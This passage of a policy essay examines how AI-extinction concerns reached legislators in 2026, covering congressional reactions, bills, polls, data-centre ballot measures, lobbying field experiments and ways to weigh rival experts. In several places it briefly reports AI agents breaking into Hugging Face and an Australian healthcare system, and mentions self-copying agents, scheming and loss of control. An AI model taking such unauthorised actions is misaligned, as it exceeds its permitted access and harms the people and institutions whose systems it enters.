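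The loudest demands in Congress came two months later. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, announced that he had quit and given up his shares. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

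Coxon's statement was about what developers believe, so his colleagues could confirm it, which they could not have done with a forecast. But "could" may mean a chance of 1% or 50%, and legislators who repeated the warning rarely said which. It is also unclear how much of the reaction was due to Coxon, because fuller reports on the Hugging Face breach had appeared in August and Sanders had announced his ban five days before Coxon spoke. This fits Kingdon's observation that one event mostly adds to an existing concern.

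On 16 September, Sanders hosted a closed briefing at the Capitol. The announced speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). None of the three is a sceptic. Hinton told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI, and that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards. Sanders had invited both parties, but the only Republican to come was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Schumer had drawn a much larger and more mixed audience three years earlier with Republican co-hosts, whereas most Republicans take an invitation from Sanders as a cue to stay away.

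The campaigners also had little time. When Coxon's warning spread, the House had four working days left before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for passing a law before the vote as "essentially shut". To speed up passage, Kennedy asked the Senate to approve by unanimous consent his bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems. A single objection blocks a bill under that procedure, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

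Legislators had few finished bills to choose from in 2023 and several in 2026, though someone objected to each. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the broadest, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it the support of some safety advocates and Democrats. Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted a kill switch that, unlike Kennedy's, the government could order companies to use. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on another bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senator Mark Warner thought that bill was well-intentioned but too focused on reports written after an incident.

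| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | ChatGPT's sudden success; warnings from scientists and company heads | A real breach by AI agents; warnings from company employees |
| Proposals | Outlines of licensing and auditing, with few finished bills | Competing bills, from kill switches to a ban on superintelligence |
| Politics | Parties shared control of Congress; an election year followed | President and Speaker opposed new rules; the House was about to leave for the campaign |
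| Result | A roadmap and an executive order; no law on catastrophic risk | A voluntary accord between Trump and six companies; no law by 4 December |

The accord, which the companies signed in September, relies mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits. Under Kingdon's theory, an agreement like this might close the policy window by making the problem seem solved. The accord did not stop the investigations. Hawley had already opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about a security scandal that might have let advanced chips reach China. The scandal had little to do with superintelligence, but Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang's conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing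 AI’s worst harms* (2026). She tied her proposal to a current problem, as the supporters of public transport did.

Sanders's Senate speech on 2 December contained all three of Kingdon's ingredients. For the problem, he listed recent failures in air travel, banking and email, and said an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system (Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). His proposal was the bill he had introduced in September. For the politics, he cited opinion polls and local votes against data centres. He told senators not to rely on his opinion of the danger, because he was no expert, and quoted Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Musk.

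Some of the incidents were weak evidence of a danger to humanity. A bank outage can have an ordinary cause, and the list mixed failures with attacks that criminals carried out using AI. The speech also came in the last weeks of a Congress that was never going to pass the bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Sanders planned to reintroduce it in January, so the speech makes most sense as an attempt to get superintelligence onto the new majority's agenda.

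### Who changed their minds

None of the members Solender quoted said Coxon had changed their mind. Several had taken their position long before. Lieu, for instance, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

After Hinton's briefing, Warren, a senator better known for her work on banks, said that these were the last few minutes in which people could keep meaningful control of self-copying AI agents. She did not say what she had believed before the briefing. Kennedy argued that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be worth taking seriously, a view that doesn't require thinking the danger likely. He also thought Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution.

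The surge therefore had a clearer effect on how urgently legislators treated AI than on what they believed about it. This matters for campaigners because a legislator who has moved AI up a list of priorities can move it down again when the news changes.

Others remained unconvinced, for different reasons. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would end America's lead over China. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed with Trump but still wanted the industry to write the first rules.

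Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* reported that two House Republicans, Roger Williams and Ralph Norman, objected to government intervention in principle. "I'm for limited government," Norman said. Better evidence about AI would probably not change his position much, because his objection rests on what Sabatier and Weible would call a deep core belief.

Warner called talk of human extinction "over the top", but in the same interview he said he wanted safety standards by the end of the year because swarms of AI agents might take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. As his example shows, a legislator can reject the safeguards coalition's worst-case scenario and still vote for much of its programme, though not for a ban on superintelligence.

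An anonymous senior Democrat on a congressional committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and told Solender that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Stark warnings attract attention quickly, but they also make some listeners stop listening. The Democrat still supported a special committee on AI because it could "do that work for me".

### Emails from constituents

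Campaigners also try to reach legislators through their constituents. ControlAI's website helps visitors write to their representatives, and Britons have used it to send more than 10,000 emails. The campaign estimates, according to lgonza, that these emails won between five and 10 supporters, which is one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI's briefings won about one supporter for every two meetings.

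If all the emails had gone to the 650 MPs, each would have received about 15 over the whole campaign, and an MP's office can receive more than that in a day. Emails sent through a campaign website also tend to look alike. Congressional staff have told the Congressional Management Foundation, which studies how Congress works, that personal letters influence undecided members more than form letters do. A personal letter takes more effort, so it is better evidence that a voter cares.

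The estimate may still be too low, because an MP who has had a few emails about superintelligence may be more willing to accept a meeting, and lgonza would then attribute the signature to the meeting. It may also be too high, because some of those who signed after an email might have signed anyway. But emails are cheaper than briefings, since volunteers send them for free and ControlAI has to pay for an adviser's time at every briefing.

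### What the polls measure

In September 2026, 64% of Americans told AP and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing "too fast". Sanders cited a poll in which 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate it. Someone worried about their job, their children or the power of large companies could give these answers without having thought about extinction.

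Other polls ask about extinction directly. About two thirds of Americans told Politico there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. This is better evidence for campaigners, but "moderate" has no fixed meaning. One respondent may well call a 1% chance moderate because everybody's life is at stake, while another may use the same word for a 30% chance.

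Polls give a very different impression when they ask people to compare AI with other dangers. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to people worried about existential risk, asked about 2,400 Americans which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. Only about 4% chose AI, far fewer than chose nuclear war. The share may have risen since, because the AI systems of 2023 were much weaker. The two results do not conflict, since most people may accept that AI could destroy humanity when a pollster suggests it, even if few think of it first.

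Advocates commission polls too. YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% supported a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults later that year and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

Both samples were large enough, but the sponsor's influence is in the questions. The 64% includes both people who want proof of safety and people who want superhuman AI never to exist, so it doesn't show how many would support a permanent ban. "Smarter than human" is also vague, since AI already beats people at chess and on many exams. Neither result shows how many people would still want a ban after hearing that it might delay new medicines or let China develop superhuman AI first. Opponents of a ban could commission a poll that mentioned only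 those drawbacks and get a much lower figure.

Polls like these are reasonable evidence that a legislator could support strict rules without offending most voters, but much weaker evidence that anyone would choose a candidate based on the issue.

### Did voters ask for a ban?

After the November 2026 elections, some Democrats said voters had told them to act on AI. Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, called the results an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Sanders said local votes on data centres had sent "an unmistakable message".

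On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and in 40 of them they chose the side that wanted more limits. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Sanders's figure of 46 out of 47 is also correct, because it includes measures from earlier in the year (Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*).

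No state voted as a whole on banning data centres, and most of the local measures were milder than a full ban. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) wrongly claimed that all 10 states had voted to ban them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans and 12 partial ones, with 11 of the 17 in Ohio. The Ohio city of Trenton prohibited data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour. Other measures were temporary, lasting 180 days for example, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

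Voters gave local reasons for opposing data centres. Ohioans complained about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret (WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026)). People in focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used to spy on them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks broader anxieties about AI also shaped people's views of data centres, and he may be right. Exit polls by CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a data centre in their community. But those voters could have been thinking of harms such as unemployment or poor schoolwork rather than extinction.

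People can oppose a local data centre without wanting a ban on superintelligence. A homeowner in Trenton may not mind a data centre in Nevada, and someone who wants superintelligence banned may welcome a data centre that runs hospital software. The ballot results are much better evidence of public support for Sanders's other bill, the moratorium on new data centres. But Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against reading the results as a national mandate even for the moratorium, because some places want the investment.

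Polls seem to disagree about whether AI decided how people voted for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. In a poll by Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, only 1% said that AI drove their vote, which put it last on the list. The results most likely differ because a voter can name several major factors but only one most important factor. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

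The Cygnal figure allows a rough estimate of the electoral pressure. Suppose that 1% of voters decide on AI alone, and that four fifths of them prefer the candidate with stricter rules. That candidate gains a lead of

0.01 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points, which matters only in a very close race. The effect could be larger if AI makes people more worried about prices and jobs, which decide many more votes.

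Politicians have reacted to the anger over data centres. Mamo noticed that Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from different parties, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, made the issue central to their winning campaigns. A politician can doubt or attack data centres without promising to ban superintelligence.

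The elections therefore gave legislators no mandate for a ban, though those who already favour a ban now have less reason to fear the voters. The results support regulation in general somewhat more strongly than they support a ban. In the Cygnal poll, voters named AI companies and data centres among the industries Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

A campaign that wanted a real mandate could put its question directly to voters. In December 2026 a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, to halt all frontier AI development. It was modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which put the freeze on the ballot in nine states in 1982 and won in eight. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour the following year, but the Senate rejected the idea, President Reagan opposed it, and the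 United States never adopted the freeze.

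## What experiments with legislators show

ControlAI cannot tell how many of its signatories would have signed without a briefing, and nobody knows how much of the alarm in Congress in September 2026 was due to Jacob Coxon. Researchers can answer questions like these by choosing at random which legislators receive a message. The legislators who get it should otherwise resemble those who don't. If the groups later differ in behavior by more than chance would explain, the message probably caused the difference.

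Before a message about AI affects a law, someone in a legislator's office usually has to open it, the office has to agree to a meeting, the meeting has to change what the legislator believes, and the legislator has to take a public position and then vote. Most experiments test only one or two of these steps, and on subjects much more ordinary than human extinction.

### Opening an email about AI

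The experiment closest to the subject tests the earliest step in winning over legislators. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only a description of the organisation. The emails also presented AI either as a matter of technological competition or as an ethical problem. According to a summary in The Living Library, one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about competition between the United States and China.

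Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on links to further reading, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, so the two worked about equally well. The ethical and competitive versions also did equally well. Offices in more professional legislatures, which have longer sessions and more staff, responded more strongly to both stories and expert information. So did offices in states with less experience of AI policy.

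The percentages are relative, so the absolute increases may be small. If 5% of the control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would raise that to 6.7%, or 17 more offices in every 1,000. Clicks are also weak evidence of what the reader thought afterwards, and the reader may have been an aide rather than the legislator.

### Getting a meeting

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether being known as a donor helps people get meetings with senior officials in Congress. They worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All these members had given money to political campaigns, but the offices were randomly assigned a request that either mentioned this or described them only as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the members were donors.

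This would have been much harder to learn by watching how legislators treat their own donors and other people's donors. A legislator may be just as attentive to a rich stranger who might donate later, so both groups could get the same treatment even if money mattered a great deal.

The experiment shows that money helps people get a meeting with someone important, but not that the meeting changes anything. Still, a small nonprofit that can't mention donations should expect to meet mostly aides in Washington, as ControlAI has.

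### Changing beliefs and policies in Brazil

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. Each could then bid for the findings of a study of such a programme, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36.

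Officials who saw a result moved their own estimate roughly a third of the way towards it, so a mayor who expected a gain of 10 and read about a gain of 20 would typically end up at about 13. About a quarter did not change their estimate at all. On average, officials gave more weight to larger studies, and they did not dismiss findings that contradicted their opinions. But the researchers measured these changes only minutes after showing the results.

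The second experiment lasted much longer. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. A local instructor presented the results of several trials and handed out a short brief. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities.

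In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by 10.3 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about zero to 21 points. Because most of the invited mayors stayed away, the effect per invitation was also much smaller:

0.379 × 10.3 ≈ 3.9 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have acted because the session reminded them that such letters existed, regardless of the research findings. The policy was also cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and mayors could adopt it without persuading a parliament.

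### Taking a position

The most useful experiments for a briefing group took place in an American state legislature. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes working there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members. He does not name the state, but he calls it Southern in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

Zelizer chose 16 bills about veterans and met 76 legislators, nearly all of them in person and one at a time. For each legislator he drew four bills at random and explained what problem each one addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up a student's scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. He told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. He compared the four bills he explained to each legislator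 with the 12 he did not. Across all 16 bills, this gave him 1,216 pairs of legislators and bills to study.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had explained to them and 8.1% of the bills he had not, a difference of 5.4 points (95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10). The effect was about the same for bills that later reached the floor, where everyone would have heard of them, so he probably did more than remind legislators that the bills existed.

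The two percentages also show why a campaign needs a control group. Without one, Zelizer might have credited his briefings with all the cosponsorships that followed, exaggerating their effect two and a half times. ControlAI's rate of about one signature for every two meetings was also measured without a control group, though it may exaggerate the effect less, because few politicians would sign a statement about extinction unless someone asked them to.

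Zelizer's briefings criticised one bill, which contained a serious drafting error. Legislators who heard about the error were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than the others, of whom 93% voted for it. They were also about 16 points less likely to cosponsor it, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. He singled out this bill after the fact, so the result is only suggestive. But it should worry ControlAI, because its own draft bill sets a penalty for an offence that doesn't exist, and an opponent could explain that error to an MP in a minute.

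The briefings mainly worked on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. They raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7% among legislators with an average record of such support, but made little difference among those who rarely backed the sponsor. Information can therefore push legislators further apart, by helping sympathetic ones act on their views while barely affecting the rest.

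### How positions spread between colleagues

Zelizer repeated the experiment the following year with 81 legislators and 16 more bills. Most members shared an office suite, often with a friend, so he could also test whether briefing one legislator influenced another. In offices where he had briefed nobody on a bill, legislators cosponsored it about 10% of the time.

| Whom Zelizer briefed on the bill | Increase in cosponsorship |
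|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 points |
| The officemate only | 3.5 points |
| Both | 11.8 points |

An officemate's briefing was therefore almost as effective as the legislator's own. When both were briefed, the effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. If the effects simply added up, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. Zelizer's published version, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, concludes that cues from colleagues complement other information rather than replace it.

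Two earlier studies found no important influence of this kind. One relied on the lottery for congressional offices. Zelizer's legislators mostly chose their officemates, and people may listen to a friend but ignore a neighbor they got by lottery.

An officemate's briefing raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor, but by only 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Legislators apparently look to colleagues when they will soon have to vote. If this holds for AI, the first supporters of a ban may have little influence on their colleagues while the ban has no prospect of a vote. ControlAI tries to get around this by asking its supporters for introductions instead of waiting for their colleagues to seek advice.

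In the second year, an advocate for a veterans' organisation gave some of the briefings, making this the part of the experiment that most resembles lobbying. Zelizer (2018) reports in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* that his own briefings that year raised cosponsorship by an estimated 4.4 points and the advocate's by 0.7, after adjusting for differences between bills and legislators. Each estimate could be wrong by about seven points in either direction, so the experiment was too small to show whether legislators trust an advocate less than a member of the legislature's staff.

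In a third experiment, new members from both parties met to discuss bills that they had drawn at random. The discussions increased cosponsorship and votes for those bills, most of all among members outside the sponsor's party. Normally, legislators were less willing to support a bill from the other party even when their voting records suggested they would agree with it, and discussion almost removed this reluctance. The AI safety caucus that House members from both parties joined in November 2026 might have a similar effect if its members discuss bills with each other.

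### Changing votes

In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about spending proposals that the governor had put to the legislature. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

This suggests that a campaign could influence votes on AI by sending each legislator a poll of local voters. But in a later field experiment, most state legislators did not care to learn what their constituents thought. Answers to polls about AI also vary widely with the wording, so a legislator would have good reason to distrust a poll from a campaign group. The New Mexico poll instead asked about a particular budget.

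Daniel Bergan's experiment with an email lobbying campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire also found a substantial effect on votes. ControlAI's emails from constituents, by contrast, seem to have won very few supporters. This may be because the New Hampshire legislators had a bill to vote on, and it dealt with a danger voters already knew about.

Some legislators may privately agree with a campaign but fear that voters will think them eccentric. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler had state legislators send letters to a random selection of constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. The recipients' opinions moved significantly towards their legislator's. A politician who takes an unusual position on AI and explains it may therefore persuade some voters, though the experiment does not show that voters would change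 their minds about extinction.

### Why success at one step may not lead to the next

| Step | Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a message | Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state legislative offices | Engagement up 34% with stories, 28% with expert information |
| Taking a meeting | Kalla and Broockman | 191 congressional offices | Senior officials three to four times as available to donors |
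| Changing a belief | Hjort and colleagues | 764 Brazilian officials | Beliefs moved about a third of the way to the evidence |
| Taking a position | Zelizer, first study | 76 state legislators, 16 bills | Cosponsorship up from 8.1% to 13.5% |
| Voting | Butler and Nickerson | New Mexico's legislature | Votes closer to constituents' views |
| Adopting a policy | Hjort and colleagues | 1,818 Brazilian mayors | Adoption up 10.3 points among those who attended |

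Multiplying these effects together can overstate what a campaign could achieve, because the people a better message wins over at one step are often the least committed, and many of them drop out at the next.

For example, a plain email might lead 50 offices in 1,000 to click on a link, while a story might lead 67 to do so. If 20 of the original 50 agreed to a meeting but only one of the extra 17 did, the story would raise clicks by 34% but meetings by only 5%. The story may still be worth using, because it costs nothing extra. But a campaign that chose its messages by counting clicks could easily choose one that attracts curious readers who take no further action.

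Campaigns can also win votes without persuading legislators on the issue itself. The legislators in New Mexico may have changed their votes because they learned what voters wanted, without changing their opinion of the governor's proposals. An MP could likewise vote for AI rules to please constituents while remaining sure that superintelligence is science fiction. That vote is as useful to the campaign as one from a convinced MP, at least until the constituents lose interest.

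### What may differ when the subject is extinction

The bills in Zelizer's research were popular and had little organised opposition, and legislators could check most of what he told them against the text of the bill or an estimate of its cost. A legislator who hears that superintelligence could kill everyone will soon hear from an investor or another scientist that it won't, and can't look up who is right. The mayors in Brazil sensibly gave more weight to larger studies, but superintelligence has never been built, so there are no past cases to study.

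The incentives also differ. A mayor who sends reminder letters collects more tax and can spend it before the next election. Voters don't reward a legislator for helping prevent human extinction, because they can't see a disaster that didn't happen. The danger is also global, so most of the benefit of one country's law goes to people in other countries, who can't vote for its legislators.

Companies' own efforts may make legislators less willing to act. In a survey experiment, researchers showed state legislators messages from constituents, some of which mentioned *private politics*, meaning attempts to change companies' behaviour without going through government. These mentions made Republicans in particular less likely to say they would act. The researchers attribute this to legislators getting less credit for such changes and feeling less needed. Voluntary pauses and the White House accord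 could have the same effect on AI bills, though legislators' survey answers are weaker evidence than their votes.

Party loyalties also matter more now. Jacobson and colleagues found that early American policymaking on AI appeared bipartisan, and legislators could then read an email about AI without wondering which party it favored. Many Republicans now associate the subject with Bernie Sanders. Zelizer's briefings had little effect on legislators unsympathetic to a bill's sponsor, so the same briefing about AI would probably work less well on those Republicans today than a few years ago.

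Some lessons probably do apply to extinction. Many legislators had no firm opinion even on bills that affected few people, and a short conversation with somebody they trusted persuaded some of them. Legislators know even less about superintelligence than about veterans' scholarships, so campaigners may have more to teach them. Stories may also help, and campaigners have had more of them to tell since the Hugging Face breach. But the breach was only a sign that something far worse might happen, whereas Robert Williams's arrest was an example of the harm that the email described.

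### An experiment for a briefing group

ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by using a lottery to decide which politicians it briefs first. It wouldn't have to brief fewer people, because it has only a few advisers and some politicians already have to wait for a meeting.

The obvious design is to approach politicians in random order and compare the first ones with those still waiting. Unfortunately, this would need more politicians than Britain has. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

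*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the two groups who act. Suppose that 5% of politicians would act without a briefing, that a briefing raises this to 15%, and that one in five politicians agrees to a meeting. Across everyone approached, the share who act would rise only from 5% to 7%, and ControlAI would need about 2,200 politicians in each group. Britain has roughly 1,400 legislators altogether.

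A better design is to wait until a politician has accepted a meeting, then use the lottery to schedule it for either next month or six months from now. About 140 politicians in each group would be enough to detect a difference between 5% and 15%. ControlAI had held a little over 160 British meetings by May 2026, so it could finish the experiment in a few years, or sooner if its Canadian and American offices took part. The result would apply only to politicians who accept meetings, but those are the people ControlAI briefs.

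Both groups would have to receive the same request, because if ControlAI asked only the first group to sign something, it would learn only that people sign more often when asked. It could send everyone the same letter on the same day, after the early meetings and before the late ones. It should also count speeches and sponsored amendments, which anyone can check in the parliamentary record. A university should survey both groups about how likely they think a loss of control is.

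Politicians talk to each other, which would make the briefings look less effective than they are. If 15% of the early group signed the letter, but news of the campaign raised signatures among those still waiting from 5% to 8%, the measured effect would be 7 points instead of 10. In the United States, the news could cross state lines. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democrats from several states exchange bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. An American group could randomly choose which legislatures to brief first, but members of that chat would still hear from each other. It could also copy Zelizer's second study and record who shares an office or a chat with whom, to measure colleagues' influence separately.

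Leaders from both parties approved Zelizer's experiments, and he limited them to subjects with broad support to reduce the risk of harming the public. ControlAI's subject is more contentious, but ControlAI would hold the meetings anyway, so assigning appointments by lottery would add little to its influence. Because ControlAI would have a stake in the result, it should let outside researchers register the plan in advance and publish whatever they find, even if the briefings achieve nothing.

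One reader of García Martínez's first account thought that industry lobbyists could easily win over anyone she had persuaded. A second lottery could help to test this by choosing half of the politicians who had early meetings to hear afterwards from a well-informed sceptic, such as David Thorstad. If that half were much less likely than the rest to sign the letter, it would suggest that many of ControlAI's signatures depend on who spoke to the politician last.

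## How a non-specialist can choose between rival experts

If politicians believe whoever spoke to them last, a lobbyist can win them over by arranging the last meeting. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five better sources of evidence for a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

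### Judging the debate

Legislators are novices about only part of the AI dispute. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only specialists can check it and *exoteric* if anybody can. The claim that scheming will get worse as AI systems improve is esoteric. But the question of whether a ban would work if China ignored it is mostly exoteric, and a legislator who has spent years on a defence committee may judge it better than a computer scientist.

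A novice who can't tell whether experts' answers are correct can still watch how they argue. One expert may answer every point her opponent makes, while he leaves hers unanswered. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority* and thinks it is some evidence that she knows more. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because a coach can teach them.

No AI coalition clearly wins by this test. David Thorstad answers the main arguments about power-seeking one by one, but his critique does not cover passive loss of control. ControlAI answers the charge of hype better than the question of how to enforce a ban abroad. People who want to wait for clearer evidence have not explained what they would do if it arrived too late. A legislator can use the debate to find the weaknesses in each case, but only if the experts have to answer each other. A committee could ask each witness to write down the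 other side's best argument beforehand and reply to it.

### Counting endorsements

Other experts' agreement seems easier to use, because anyone can count names. Goldman shows why counting is not enough. An endorsement has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an expert would endorse a true warning 60% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. A legislator can update a belief by turning it into odds:

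new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a warning about AI is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three experts then endorse it independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become

(1/9) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/9,

which is a belief of 8/17, or about 47%. If the second and third experts only repeated what the first one told them, the legislator should count one endorsement. The odds are then 2 to 9, and belief rises only to 2/11, or about 18%.

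For any two experts *X* and *Y* who both endorse a claim *H*, the combined likelihood ratio is

[*P*(*X* endorses | *H*) ÷ *P*(*X* endorses | not *H*)] × [*P*(*Y* endorses | *X* endorses, *H*) ÷ *P*(*Y* endorses | *X* endorses, not *H*)].

The second bracket is how often *Y* agrees with *X* when *X* is right, divided by how often *Y* agrees when *X* is wrong. For a disciple who believes everything a guru believes, it equals 1, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence. It also equals 1 for someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong.

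Even if a second expert learned an argument from the first, Goldman counts the second expert's opinion as extra evidence if that expert examined the first's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and would have disagreed if any had succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell know the same arguments, but each is capable of finding a flaw in them, so their three opinions are worth more than one and probably less than three independent ones.

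| Evidence for a claim that starts at 10% | Combined likelihood ratio | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three endorsements that all rest on one source | 2 | 18% |
| Three partly independent endorsements (ratios of 2, 1.3 and 1.3) | 3.4 | 27% |
| Three independent endorsements | 8 | 47% |
| Three independent endorsements and two independent sceptics (ratio of ½ each) | 2 | 18% |

Long lists can make a claim look much stronger than it is. Ten independent endorsements, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise belief from 10% to over 99%. Anyone who counted all the signatures on the Future of Life Institute's statement this way would be almost certain it was true, but most of the signatories presumably relied on the same few scientists, so their signatures are not independent. Organisers also publish the names of people who signed but not of those who refused,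 so readers can't tell whether a hundred names came from 110 invitations or 10,000.

Lists of signatories can also make a claim look weaker than it is. A legislator who sees Prince Harry's name may dismiss the list, although his signature doesn't make Hinton's less meaningful. Some people who agree with a statement don't sign it because they dislike the wording or fear their employer. The side with fewer names may also have the better evidence. Goldman would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

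The endorsements in the AI dispute are good evidence against the view that only cranks worry about extinction. They are much less useful for choosing between the prohibition and safeguards coalitions, because people in both signed the 2023 statement. A member of the light-touch coalition can also accept the warning and still think regulation would make matters worse.

### Appraisals by third parties

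Goldman treats degrees, prizes and professional posts as appraisals by other experts. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn about extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the warnings. The prize shows that all three deserve a hearing, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between them.

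Politicians can learn more from a review of the evidence than from comparing the experts themselves. The best-known such review is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's 2023 summit. Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and some 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The report reviews the science and does not recommend policies. It found that experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

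A legislator who reads the International AI Safety Report can reject two claims lobbyists might make: that scientists agree disaster is coming, and that no serious scientist expects one. Governments with different interests nominated the panel, so a single campaign is unlikely to have produced its conclusions. But Bengio, who chairs the report, has since signed a call for prohibition, which sceptics may hold against the report. It also goes out of date quickly. The second edition came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

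The report therefore supports the prohibition and safeguards coalitions' view that loss of control is a serious question, and the sceptics' view that it is still an open one. A legislator can't use it to decide whether to vote for a ban or for compulsory testing.

### Interests and track records

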